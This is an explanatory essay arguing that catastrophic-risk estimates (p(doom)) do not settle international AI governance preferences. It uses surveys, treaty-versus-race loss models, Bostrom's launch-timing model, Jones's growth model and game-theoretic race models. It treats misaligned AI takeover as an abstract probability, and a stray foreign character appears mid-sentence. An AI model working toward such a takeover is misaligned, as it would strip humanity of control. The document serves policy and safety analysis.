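# Why beliefs about catastrophic AI risk do not settle preferences on international AI governance

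## What a risk estimate measures and which policies it might predict

International AI governance is the set of treaties, institutions and national policies through which states steer the development and use of artificial intelligence across borders. Much of the argument about it concerns catastrophic AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. People often state their estimate of that chance as a single probability, called their p(doom). People with similar estimates want very different things from governments, so the number alone does not show whether someone favors strict international controls or none.

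Suppose two advisers to the same government both put p(doom) at 20 percent. One wants a treaty under which every country stops building more capable AI, because she thinks no one in any country knows how to control a system much smarter than people. The other wants his own country to build such a system first, in secured facilities, because he thinks a treaty would collapse and a careless rival would get there instead. Both positions are consistent with the estimate, and better evidence for it would not bring the advisers any closer to agreement. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a LessWrong post, suggests that if an employee of a leading AI company puts the figure at 80 percent, there is little left to dispute about the overall situation, and the disagreement is about what people in that job should do.

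### What a stated p(doom) leaves open

Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), lists several meanings of the term. It can be the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200. It can also be the probability that everyone dies soon after somebody builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people) or superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything). King thinks there are about ten more. A person who doubts that superintelligence will arrive soon, but fears it greatly if it does, could consistently put the probability at 2 percent for the next 5 to 10 years and at 60 percent for the period soon after superintelligence is built.

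The outcome being estimated is as unsettled as the period. "Doom" may mean only extinction, or it may include a permanent loss of control in which most people go on living. If the definition of risk includes much smaller harms, the probability can exceed 50 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). Those probabilities are alarming, but the threshold is on the scale of a bad industrial accident or a large hurricane.

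For a question about governance, the most damaging gap is a different one: the number usually comes with no statement of what governments will do. A commenter on King's post points out that p(doom) under effective global regulation might be much lower than p(doom) if nobody acts, and complains that an unconditional figure makes the risk look like a constant of nature. One person may say 5 percent because she expects a strong treaty, another because he thinks the technology is harmless. (The arithmetic of such conditional risks comes in the next section.)

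Survey questions about extinction risk differ in whether they tell respondents what to assume about outside intervention. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which several groups of AI researchers each received one of three versions of an extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used one of those versions with the audience of a talk at Harvard and added an instruction: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention."

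| Event whose probability people estimated | Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 AI researchers | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 AI researchers | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 89 people at the Harvard talk, before it began | in the 40–60% range | 50.5% |

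To answer the researchers' question, respondents have to guess how governments will behave and factor that into their estimate. The Harvard question removes most of that guesswork. A person who expects strict regulation could honestly answer 5 percent to the researchers' question and 50 percent to the Harvard one. But the whole gap between the medians can't be attributed to the added clause, because the surveys differed in other ways. The Harvard audience had chosen to hear Soares present the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they picked from ranges whereas the researchers typed in a number, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Kestin and Soares note all of these differences and say only that the clause may have pushed answers upward.

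The researchers' median estimate was higher for a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI than for one caused by AI advances in general, even though the first is a case of the second and so can't be more probable. No individual was inconsistent, since nobody saw both versions of the question, but the result suggests that describing a vivid mechanism raises the answer. Adding a deadline of 100 years, which ought to lower the answer, left the median unchanged.

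### Whether such numbers should inform policy at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments should not act on these estimates however carefully the question is worded. They say a forecaster has only a few ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to cite past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction through AI has no comparable set of past events. Some forecasters have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as stand-ins, but these give no information about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system. Another way is to use a trustworthy model. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the large ones that nobody has seen. No such model exists for AI, where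 the unknowns are technical progress and governance.

That leaves judgement, and judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another about extinction risks. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, with the middle half of experts between 0.25 and 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written rationales and found few quantitative models and the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

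A good track record may not show that a forecaster can be trusted on rare risks. Suppose forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows the same but never reports a probability below $\epsilon = 1\%$, and so exaggerates every risk below that floor. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only a fraction $\epsilon$ of events. On those events, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic scoring rule is of order $\epsilon$, so the average advantage over all events is of order $\epsilon^2$. Chance variation in the average score shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ forecasts, so detecting G's exaggeration takes about $1/\epsilon^4$ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes about a trillion. A person could therefore overstate extinction risk a hundredfold and still have an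 excellent record on elections and wars.

The rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is political. They hold that when restrictions on AI heavily burden some people, the state in a liberal democracy owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that a guess expressed as a percentage does not meet this standard. They add that officials treat the number as a sign of optimism or pessimism. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

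Grace and colleagues concede much of this. They cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on whether the question came with examples of very unlikely events. They reply that decisions about the future have to rest on educated guesses, and that AI researchers' guesses belong in the evidence alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the work of trained forecasters. A reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor makes a sharper objection, that uncertainty weakens the case on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but a claim about whether the risk would rise or fall needs the kind of evidence they say is missing.

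Narayanan and Kapoor do have an answer, in a footnote, which is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. This looks like the real crux. If the default is that people may build what they like, a risk that nobody can quantify leaves the default in place. If the default is that nobody may expose everyone else to a possible extinction, the same ignorance counts against building. The choice between those defaults is not itself a risk estimate, and it already separates people who agree about the odds. (The policies Narayanan and Kapoor favour instead come up later, with others who doubt the catastrophe.)

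There is also a limit to what their argument establishes here. A p(doom) can be worthless as a forecast and still be a good guide to what its owner wants, just as a voter's wildly wrong belief about the crime rate may predict the vote. What would spoil it as a guide is instability. Thirty-five of the 89 people in Kestin and Soares's matched sample changed their answer after an event of about an hour, though they had heard arguments in between and some of the movement was presumably a real change of mind. If $\rho$ is the share of variation in stated estimates that reflects lasting differences in belief, random noise shrinks the correlation with policy views to

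$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}$$

even when the measure of policy views is perfect. With $\rho = 0.5$, a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as 0.35. A weak link in a survey may thus owe something to a bad thermometer.

### Asking for a policy instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, is among the people most convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, but he, like some sceptics, dislikes p(doom) and wants people to stop using it. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his reasons. He argues that the useful quantity is the probability of doom conditional on an action, and that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world. He adds that the figures are rough, that most people who give them have no training in calibration, and that the number has come to work like an astrological sign. He would rather ask,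 "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

The question would reveal the two advisers' disagreement immediately, which p(doom) does not. But commenters under the post found it no clearer than p(doom). One asked whether the policy meant a treaty, American regulation, or the policy of the twenty most important people at twenty laboratories. Another asked what counts as "prevent", since every policy leaves some probability of extinction and the question doesn't specify whether 50, 10 or 1 percent would be low enough. A third compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. Someone defended Yudkowsky by comparing the問 question to asking how to fix a broken door, where "replace the hinge" is a good answer even without a probability. That works for doors because people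 agree on how hinges work, but they have no similar agreement about what would prevent extinction from AI.

Yudkowsky's question is also less useful for studying how beliefs about risk relate to policy preferences, because the answer already includes a policy preference. For that purpose, it is better to follow the post's suggestion and ask separately how dangerous superintelligence would be if somebody built it soon with present techniques, and how great the danger is overall. The gap between the two answers reflects, among other things, how competently a person expects humanity to act.

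### The policies in dispute

Six positions recur in the debate, and they do not form a ladder from lax to strict.

- An international halt is a binding agreement among states not to build AI beyond a set capability or computing limit until they judge it safe.
- A negotiated slowdown is an agreement to pace development, for instance through limits on the growth of training runs or compulsory pauses for testing, while development continues.
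- A national project is a state-led or state-secured effort to build AGI or superintelligence inside one country or alliance.
- Pursuit of a decisive lead aims at an advantage so large that rivals can neither catch up nor resist its holder. A national project may serve this aim, but private companies can pursue it too, and a state might run a national project mainly for security.
- Binding rules on present harms or equity would commit states on matters such as surveillance, discrimination or poorer countries' access to AI. Nobody needs to believe in a catastrophe to want them.
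- The remaining position is to have no international rules and leave AI to national law, companies and markets.

Some of these policies combine easily. For example, a government could agree to rules on surveillance and still race for a lead in AI. It could not both halt AI development and race for a decisive lead, but a person may support either policy out of fear.

### What "fails to predict" can mean

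The strongest version of the claim is that risk estimates do not correlate with policy preferences, so someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 50 percent is no more likely to favour any given policy than someone who puts it at 1 percent. One good survey could refute this version.

Risk estimates may predict how much governance people want, but not which kind. Before the Harvard talk, 43 percent of Kestin and Soares's matched sample put the risk below 40 percent, yet 93 percent of the whole sample agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. Supporters of a halt and supporters of a national project could both agree with that statement. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1 percent chance of building something within a decade that humanity might not survive calls for urgent precautions, but a footnote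 acknowledges much room for disagreement about what form the response should take. The amount of governance people want also depends on how much risk they will accept, so two people with the same estimate can disagree about whether to keep pursuing world leadership in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports on a survey of national security experts, most of whom thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had already reached or passed the most they would accept to continue that pursuit.

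Finally, the correlation may be real but too weak to predict an individual's view. If perceived risk and support for a halt had a correlation of 0.3 and both followed a normal distribution, someone above the median on risk would have about a 60 percent chance of being above the median on support, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. That difference would be valuable to a campaign counting millions of voters, but it would be little help in guessing what one particular adviser wants.

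Surveys that ask the same people for a risk estimate and a policy preference can show whether, and how strongly, the two are correlated. Surveys that ask people to compare rival policies are needed to show whether the estimate also correlates with the kind of governance they prefer. Decision theory, models of AI races, published arguments and changes of position are then needed to identify the other beliefs that lead people to choose one policy over another.

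## Why the same risk estimate can favour opposite policies

An overall p(doom) is an average over the policies that governments might follow, weighted by how likely each policy seems to the person giving the number:

$$P(\text{doom}) = \sum_i P(\text{policy}_i)\,P(\text{doom}\mid\text{policy}_i)$$

The last factor is a conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe if governments follow that policy. Suppose the two advisers who both say 20 percent each think a race and a treaty equally likely. The adviser who wants a treaty may put the risk at 35 percent if states race and 5 percent if they seek a treaty. The one who wants his own country to win the race may put it at 10 percent if states race and 30 percent if they seek a treaty, because he expects the treaty to collapse. Both pairs of estimates average 20 percent, but they favour opposite policies. A third adviser might put the risk at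 20 percent in either case, and then the risk gives her no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

The average can also change without anyone learning anything new about how dangerous AI is. If a failed summit convinced all three advisers that no treaty was coming, the first would raise her p(doom) to 35 percent, the second would lower his to 10 percent, and the third would leave hers unchanged.

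### A race, a treaty and a treaty that fails

Suppose a government can either race for a decisive lead or seek a treaty that stops or slows development everywhere. One thing that can go wrong is a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity. Call its probability $m$. Another is rival domination, in which a hostile state or small group uses AI it controls to gain lasting power over everyone else. Let $x$ be the probability of that if there is no takeover. Finally, set the badness of a takeover at 1 and of a good outcome at 0, and let $d$ be the badness of domination on the same scale. The expected loss from racing is then

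$$L_{\text{race}} = m + (1-m)\,x\,d$$

Seeking a treaty gives the same formula, averaged over two cases with their own values of $m$ and $x$. If $q$ is the probability that the treaty holds,

$$L_{\text{treaty}} = q\,L_{\text{holds}} + (1-q)\,L_{\text{fails}}$$

The following numbers are illustrative, chosen to show how the model works.

| Case | $m$ | $x$ | Loss with $d = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
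| Race | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.335 |
| Treaty that holds | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.145 |
| Treaty that fails | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.448 |

In this case, a failed treaty is worse than a race because the government has held back while another party cheated. The cheating party is then more likely to win, and is probably less careful.

Two people who accept every number in the table can still have reason to favour opposite policies if they disagree about whether the treaty would hold. Suppose one gives it an even chance. Her expected loss from seeking the treaty is 0.296, compared with 0.335 from racing, so she should favour the treaty. The other gives it one chance in ten, which raises his expected loss from seeking it to 0.417, so he should favour racing. If both were sure that their government would race regardless, they would even state the same p(doom).

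The two policies cost the same when

$$q^* = \frac{L_{\text{fails}} - L_{\text{race}}}{L_{\text{fails}} - L_{\text{holds}}} \approx 0.37$$

So anyone who accepts the table should seek the treaty if they think its chance of holding is better than about 37 percent. This makes $q$ an intervening belief, meaning a belief other than the risk estimate that links the estimate to a policy. The switching point itself depends on the other numbers:

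| Change to the example | Race | Treaty holds | Treaty fails | Switch at $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.335 | 0.145 | 0.448 | 0.37 |
| Domination as bad as takeover ($d = 1$) | 0.370 | 0.190 | 0.545 | 0.49 |
| Every $m$ doubled | 0.620 | 0.240 | 0.745 | 0.25 |
| The same $m$ (0.30) in all three cases | 0.335 | 0.335 | 0.405 | 1.00 |
| Failed treaty barely worse than a race ($m = 0.31$, $x = 0.12$) | 0.335 | 0.145 | 0.351 | 0.08 |

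Doubling every $m$ lowers the switching point to 0.25, so greater fear of a takeover does favour the treaty. But other beliefs can outweigh that fear. Someone who accepts the doubled risks and gives the treaty a 20 percent chance should race (0.620 against 0.644), while someone less worried, who accepts the original risks and gives the treaty an even chance, should seek it.

Doubling the risk estimates matters only because it doubles the gap between racing and a treaty that holds, from 20 percentage points to 40. If the chance of a takeover is 30 percent in every case, the treaty is at best as good as racing, and raising that chance to 90 percent in every case doesn't change the choice. Even near-certainty of catastrophe gives a person no reason to support a treaty if they think no treaty would change the odds.

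The last row concerns the harm done by trying and failing, which people seldom state. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Its author, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, takes the danger seriously and introduced many readers to the risks of superintelligence. Signatories may cheat by moving their work into covert programmes, or accuse one another of cheating and end up in conflict. Development may shift to the least cooperative states. A ban with an exemption for national security would push the work into the military, where outsiders can see less of it. All of these raise $m$ or $x$ in the case where the treaty fails. The paper also mentions effects in the other direction, since even an unsuccessful push for a pause might bring more money into safety research. If failure leaves the world no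 worse off than a race would, the switching point drops to zero and the treaty is worth seeking however unlikely it is to hold.

Fear of domination can favour either policy, depending on who a person expects would dominate. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that AI could bring about something much worse than extinction, with most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. On that view $d$ is above 1. The commenter fears the powerful in general, including whoever would win the race on their own side. At $d = 2$ the switching point rises to 0.65, which seems to favour racing, but it falls to 0.04 if the race carries the same 30 percent chance of domination as a failed treaty.

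The model treats rivals' behaviour as a set of fixed numbers, although in reality it depends on what they expect (the next section covers models that allow for this). Any such calculation can show that people who share every risk estimate can still rationally disagree about a treaty, but it can't show that anyone reached their position this way. Someone who dislikes international institutions may first decide to favour racing and only then conclude that treaties are fragile, in which case a low $q$ is an effect of the policy preference rather than its cause. Telling these cases apart would require observing real people, for instance by checking whether those who change their minds about $q$ then change their minds about policy. The same caution applies to the models of benefits that follow, which derive what a person with certain values ought to choose.

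### The cost of waiting

So far we have considered only the ways AI could go wrong. By that measure, a treaty that permanently prevented superintelligence would score very well, even though it would also rule out any good superintelligence might do. Bostrom thinks this good could be enormous, since aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day without it. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

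His simplest calculation goes as follows. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If successful superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching at once, with a probability $p$ that everybody dies, raises life expectancy if

$$(1-p)\times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $p$ below about 97 percent. If the prize were only 20 extra years of life, the limit would fall to 33 percent, or 67 percent if those years were also twice as good.

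Now, almost nobody has to choose between launching today and never launching. In a second model, Bostrom lets the risk fall as safety research advances, while people go on dying in the meantime. Let $p_0$ be the risk today, $r$ the rate at which it declines, and $h_0$ and $h_1$ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that maximizes life expectancy is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(h_0 + r)}{h_0 - h_1}$$

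or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has dropped to about 19 percent. The next table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for people who all start from a 50 percent risk.

| Yearly fall in the risk | No discounting | Future discounted at 3% a year | Same discounting, life after launch twice as good |
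|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142.3 years | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

In the top row, people with identical beliefs about the danger should launch immediately or never, depending on how much they care about the distant future and how good they expect life after superintelligence to be. A 3 percent discount rate shrinks 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, and 40 years to about 18. The longer period is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Doubling the quality of life after launch raises it to about 72 percent.

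Where safety research makes rapid progress, these disagreements nearly vanish. If the risk falls by half every year, all three columns recommend a wait of three or four years. That makes the expected pace of safety research a second intervening belief, and probably as important as the value judgements. (It doesn't work in one direction, either. With no discounting, both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little in the first case and the job is soon done in the second.)

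Bostrom's death rate also gives a rough price for delay in the treaty example. If 2.5 percent of living people die each year, a treaty that postpones superintelligence by $t$ years deprives a share $1 - e^{-0.025t}$ of them of their chance at a much longer life. For simplicity, count each of those people as losing as much as they would in a takeover, and assume that a treaty that fails causes no delay. The loss from a treaty that holds then rises from 0.145 to

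$$1 - (1 - 0.145)\,e^{-0.025t}$$

A five-year delay brings this loss to 0.245 and moves the switching point from 0.37 to 0.56. A ten-year delay brings it to 0.334, almost exactly the loss from racing, so the treaty would have to be practically certain to hold. The risks are invented, but the result suggests why someone who takes the danger seriously might support a short agreement and oppose a long one.

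Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly to that point and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. A developer with a lead could use it to pause alone. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres were idle. He is much more wary of an open-ended international prohibition, partly because tight global enforcement would leave nobody able to continue the work, and the ban could become permanent. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

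Bostrom's argument depends a good deal on the assumption that people alive now can reach very long lives only through superintelligence. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a medical advance is, and someone more hopeful about ordinary medicine could accept his whole framework and still support a long halt.

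### Growth against extinction

Economists have approached the same trade-off from the side of prosperity. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate $g$ but has a yearly probability $\delta$ of ending humanity. Running it for longer is worthwhile as long as

$$v(c) < \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about \$250,000 and a person consumes about \$40,000 a year, so $v$ starts at about 6. With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

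How long that takes depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists express with a number $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of life then rises so slowly that it takes 40 years and a 55-fold increase in consumption to reach the limit, by which time the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. At $\gamma = 2$, well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become. With the same yearly danger, society should then stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

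Risk estimates still matter in the same model. If the yearly risk is 2 percent rather than 1, the right-hand side falls to 5, which is already below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever value of $\gamma$ it uses. Jones describes both risk figures as completely made up and notes that the range of reasonable uncertainty surely includes both. So at $\gamma = 1$, a disagreement that forecasters would consider tiny determines whether society should choose 40 years of rapid growth or never switch the AI on.

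In a second version, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

| $\gamma$ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate | AI brings infinite consumption, death rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

An adviser who puts the one-off risk at 20 percent should go ahead if $\gamma$ is close to 1. At $\gamma = 2$ she should refuse, even in exchange for infinite wealth, unless she also expects AI to make people live much longer. Jones says longer lives matter so much because they come "in the same units" as the risk. Extra money has diminishing returns, but a lower chance of dying from cancer offsets a higher chance of dying from AI almost directly.

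He acknowledges that the model leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses, then added a correction to the post in August 2025 because an error in the original code had made it stop at local optima. With the error fixed, a pause is worthwhile in some cases where the published results had none. The error is a reason not to rely on the exact output of any of these models.

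People who accept a sizeable risk from AI can still support spending to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly \$10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth \$100,000 per person, which is more than a year of national income per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. Supporters of a national project and supporters of a halt could both agree to that budget.

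### Present and future people

Bostrom's calculations take a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, and extinction would prevent all of those lives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) works out when to launch AGI if the goal is humanity's survival. As Bostrom summarizes the rule, society should wait as long as safety is improving faster than the risk of extinction from other causes accumulates.

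The two views can differ by decades on how long to wait. Suppose again that the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and suppose, for illustration, that other causes have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year. Binder's rule then gives a wait of about 38 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1 percent. Bostrom's present-focused calculation gave 9.4 years and a risk of about 19 percent. Waiting does more harm on the present-focused view because an average living person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, whereas humanity's chance of dying out is far smaller. In the treaty example, the ten-year delay that cancelled the treaty's whole advantage would do almost no harm on the impersonal view, and the switching point would return to about 0.37.

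Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He points out that selfish actors, who care about their own survival, should accept even greater risks. So spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because a selfish developer may respond to a safer system by launching it earlier.

In Jones's model, concern for future generations can favour either caution or risk-taking. When he gives the future much more weight, with $\gamma = 2$ and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI only makes people rich. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because every later generation also gets the longer lives. This rise seems to depend heavily on the choice being now or never. If a safer AI could provide the same longer lives 50 years later,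 most future generations would lose nothing by the delay, and the argument for taking a 90 percent risk today would disappear.

The same risk estimate can also favour different policies for different people alive today. In Jones's model, people with little money have more reason to gamble on much higher living standards than the rich or the very risk-averse do. Bostrom similarly argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose or less time to wait, so a policy that gives priority to the worse off would favour an earlier launch. Governments of rich and poor countries could therefore disagree about a halt even if they agree on the level of risk. Bostrom cautions that people's stated preferences may not follow these interests, since an old person may care more about a grandchild's prospects than about her own.

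Critics of Bostrom object mainly to his counting only existing people and their years of life. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argues that this calculation leaves out other things ordinary people want, such as the world's survival and living in a world they understand. Another commenter, habryka, goes further, arguing that the premise decides the answer. If only the present generation's survival matters, and only AI can prolong it, then of course humanity should gamble. By the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and if they had, humanity would probably be extinct by now.

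Bostrom replies that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, but thinks it is worth examining as one part of a more plausible mixture of views. He adds that governments act more as if they serve existing citizens than as if they give all possible future people equal weight. Habryka accepts that people care less about future generations, but says this is very different from being indifferent to extinction so long as everyone now alive stays happy. That seems right, and it limits how far the high numbers can guide a government. Adding even a modest concern for humanity's future to Bostrom's calculation could lengthen the best delay considerably, though nobody in the exchange works out by how much.

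Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, without its qualifications. The summary in *Import AI 445* by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, partly fits that prediction (Clark, 2026). Its headline ended "so we should go for it", although the line below mentioned that a pause might make sense at the very end.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström raises a different objection. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He considers it unacceptable paternalism to override them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests, when the calculation sometimes favours launching at a 95 percent risk. He thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the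 world's population. Someone who agrees with him has a reason to want an international decision whether the risk is 5 percent or 50, and whatever launch date the calculation yields.

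## How models of an AI race turn the same fear into restraint or racing

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, can replace the fixed numbers in the treaty calculation with a rival that makes its own choices. Researchers who use it to model AI races usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

### Trading safety for speed

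*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is $c - s$, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and ends in disaster for everyone with probability $1-s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the others. At $e=0$ it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

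The number $\mu$ measures how much ability counts compared with corner-cutting. If it is small, a team that skips precautions can overtake almost anyone.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All $n$ teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. But it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Gain and cost balance at

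$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is $1-s$, so it rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take risks and the strong ones are more careful. If every team knows every capability, the leader sets its safety at $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team, so a narrow lead is dangerous. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

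| Importance of ability ($\mu$) | Enmity ($e$) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model the probability of disaster depends on the conditions of the race, and different conditions can produce the same probability. When every team knows every team's capability, the risk is 67 percent both for five hostile teams with $\mu = 2$ and for two hostile teams with $\mu = 1$. Merging the five teams into two would cut the risk to 42 percent. Halving the enmity in the two-team race would cut it also to 42 percent. So two people who both put the risk at 67 percent may disagree about whether governments should consolidate the industry or build trust with their only rival.

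More teams don't always make a race more dangerous. When ability strongly affects who wins and each team knows only its own ability, adding competitors makes a weak and reckless team less likely to win.

### What the racers know about each other

In every row of the table, the teams are safest when they know nothing. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this partly depends on an assumption in the older model, that the highest score always wins. They allow for luck. If two states have scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

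$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. At $m=0$ each side is equally likely to win, and as $m$ grows the result approaches the older model's.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners raises the chance of winning by more. When capabilities are revealed, states that discover a wide gap compete less because the laggard has little hope of winning, while states that discover they are nearly tied cut corners to get ahead. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when $m$ was above about 6. It was still at least as safe for states not to know even their own capabilities as to know them privately.

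The model's examples come from the nuclear age. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force believed there might be hundreds by 1959. The United States responded by rapidly building more of its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Decisiveness changed during the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results openly. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government spent heavily on the project. It later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller feared it might ignite the atmosphere. These cases fit the model, but its makers chose them as examples, so they are weak evidence that it predicts how states behave.

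In this model, people who agree about the danger could still disagree about openness between rivals if they differ on how much luck affects AI progress. If progress follows predictably from computing power, the race is highly decisive, meaning luck has little effect on who wins, and publishing how close the rivals are could make both more reckless. If luck plays a large part, openness would more often reassure them.

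### A two-state game

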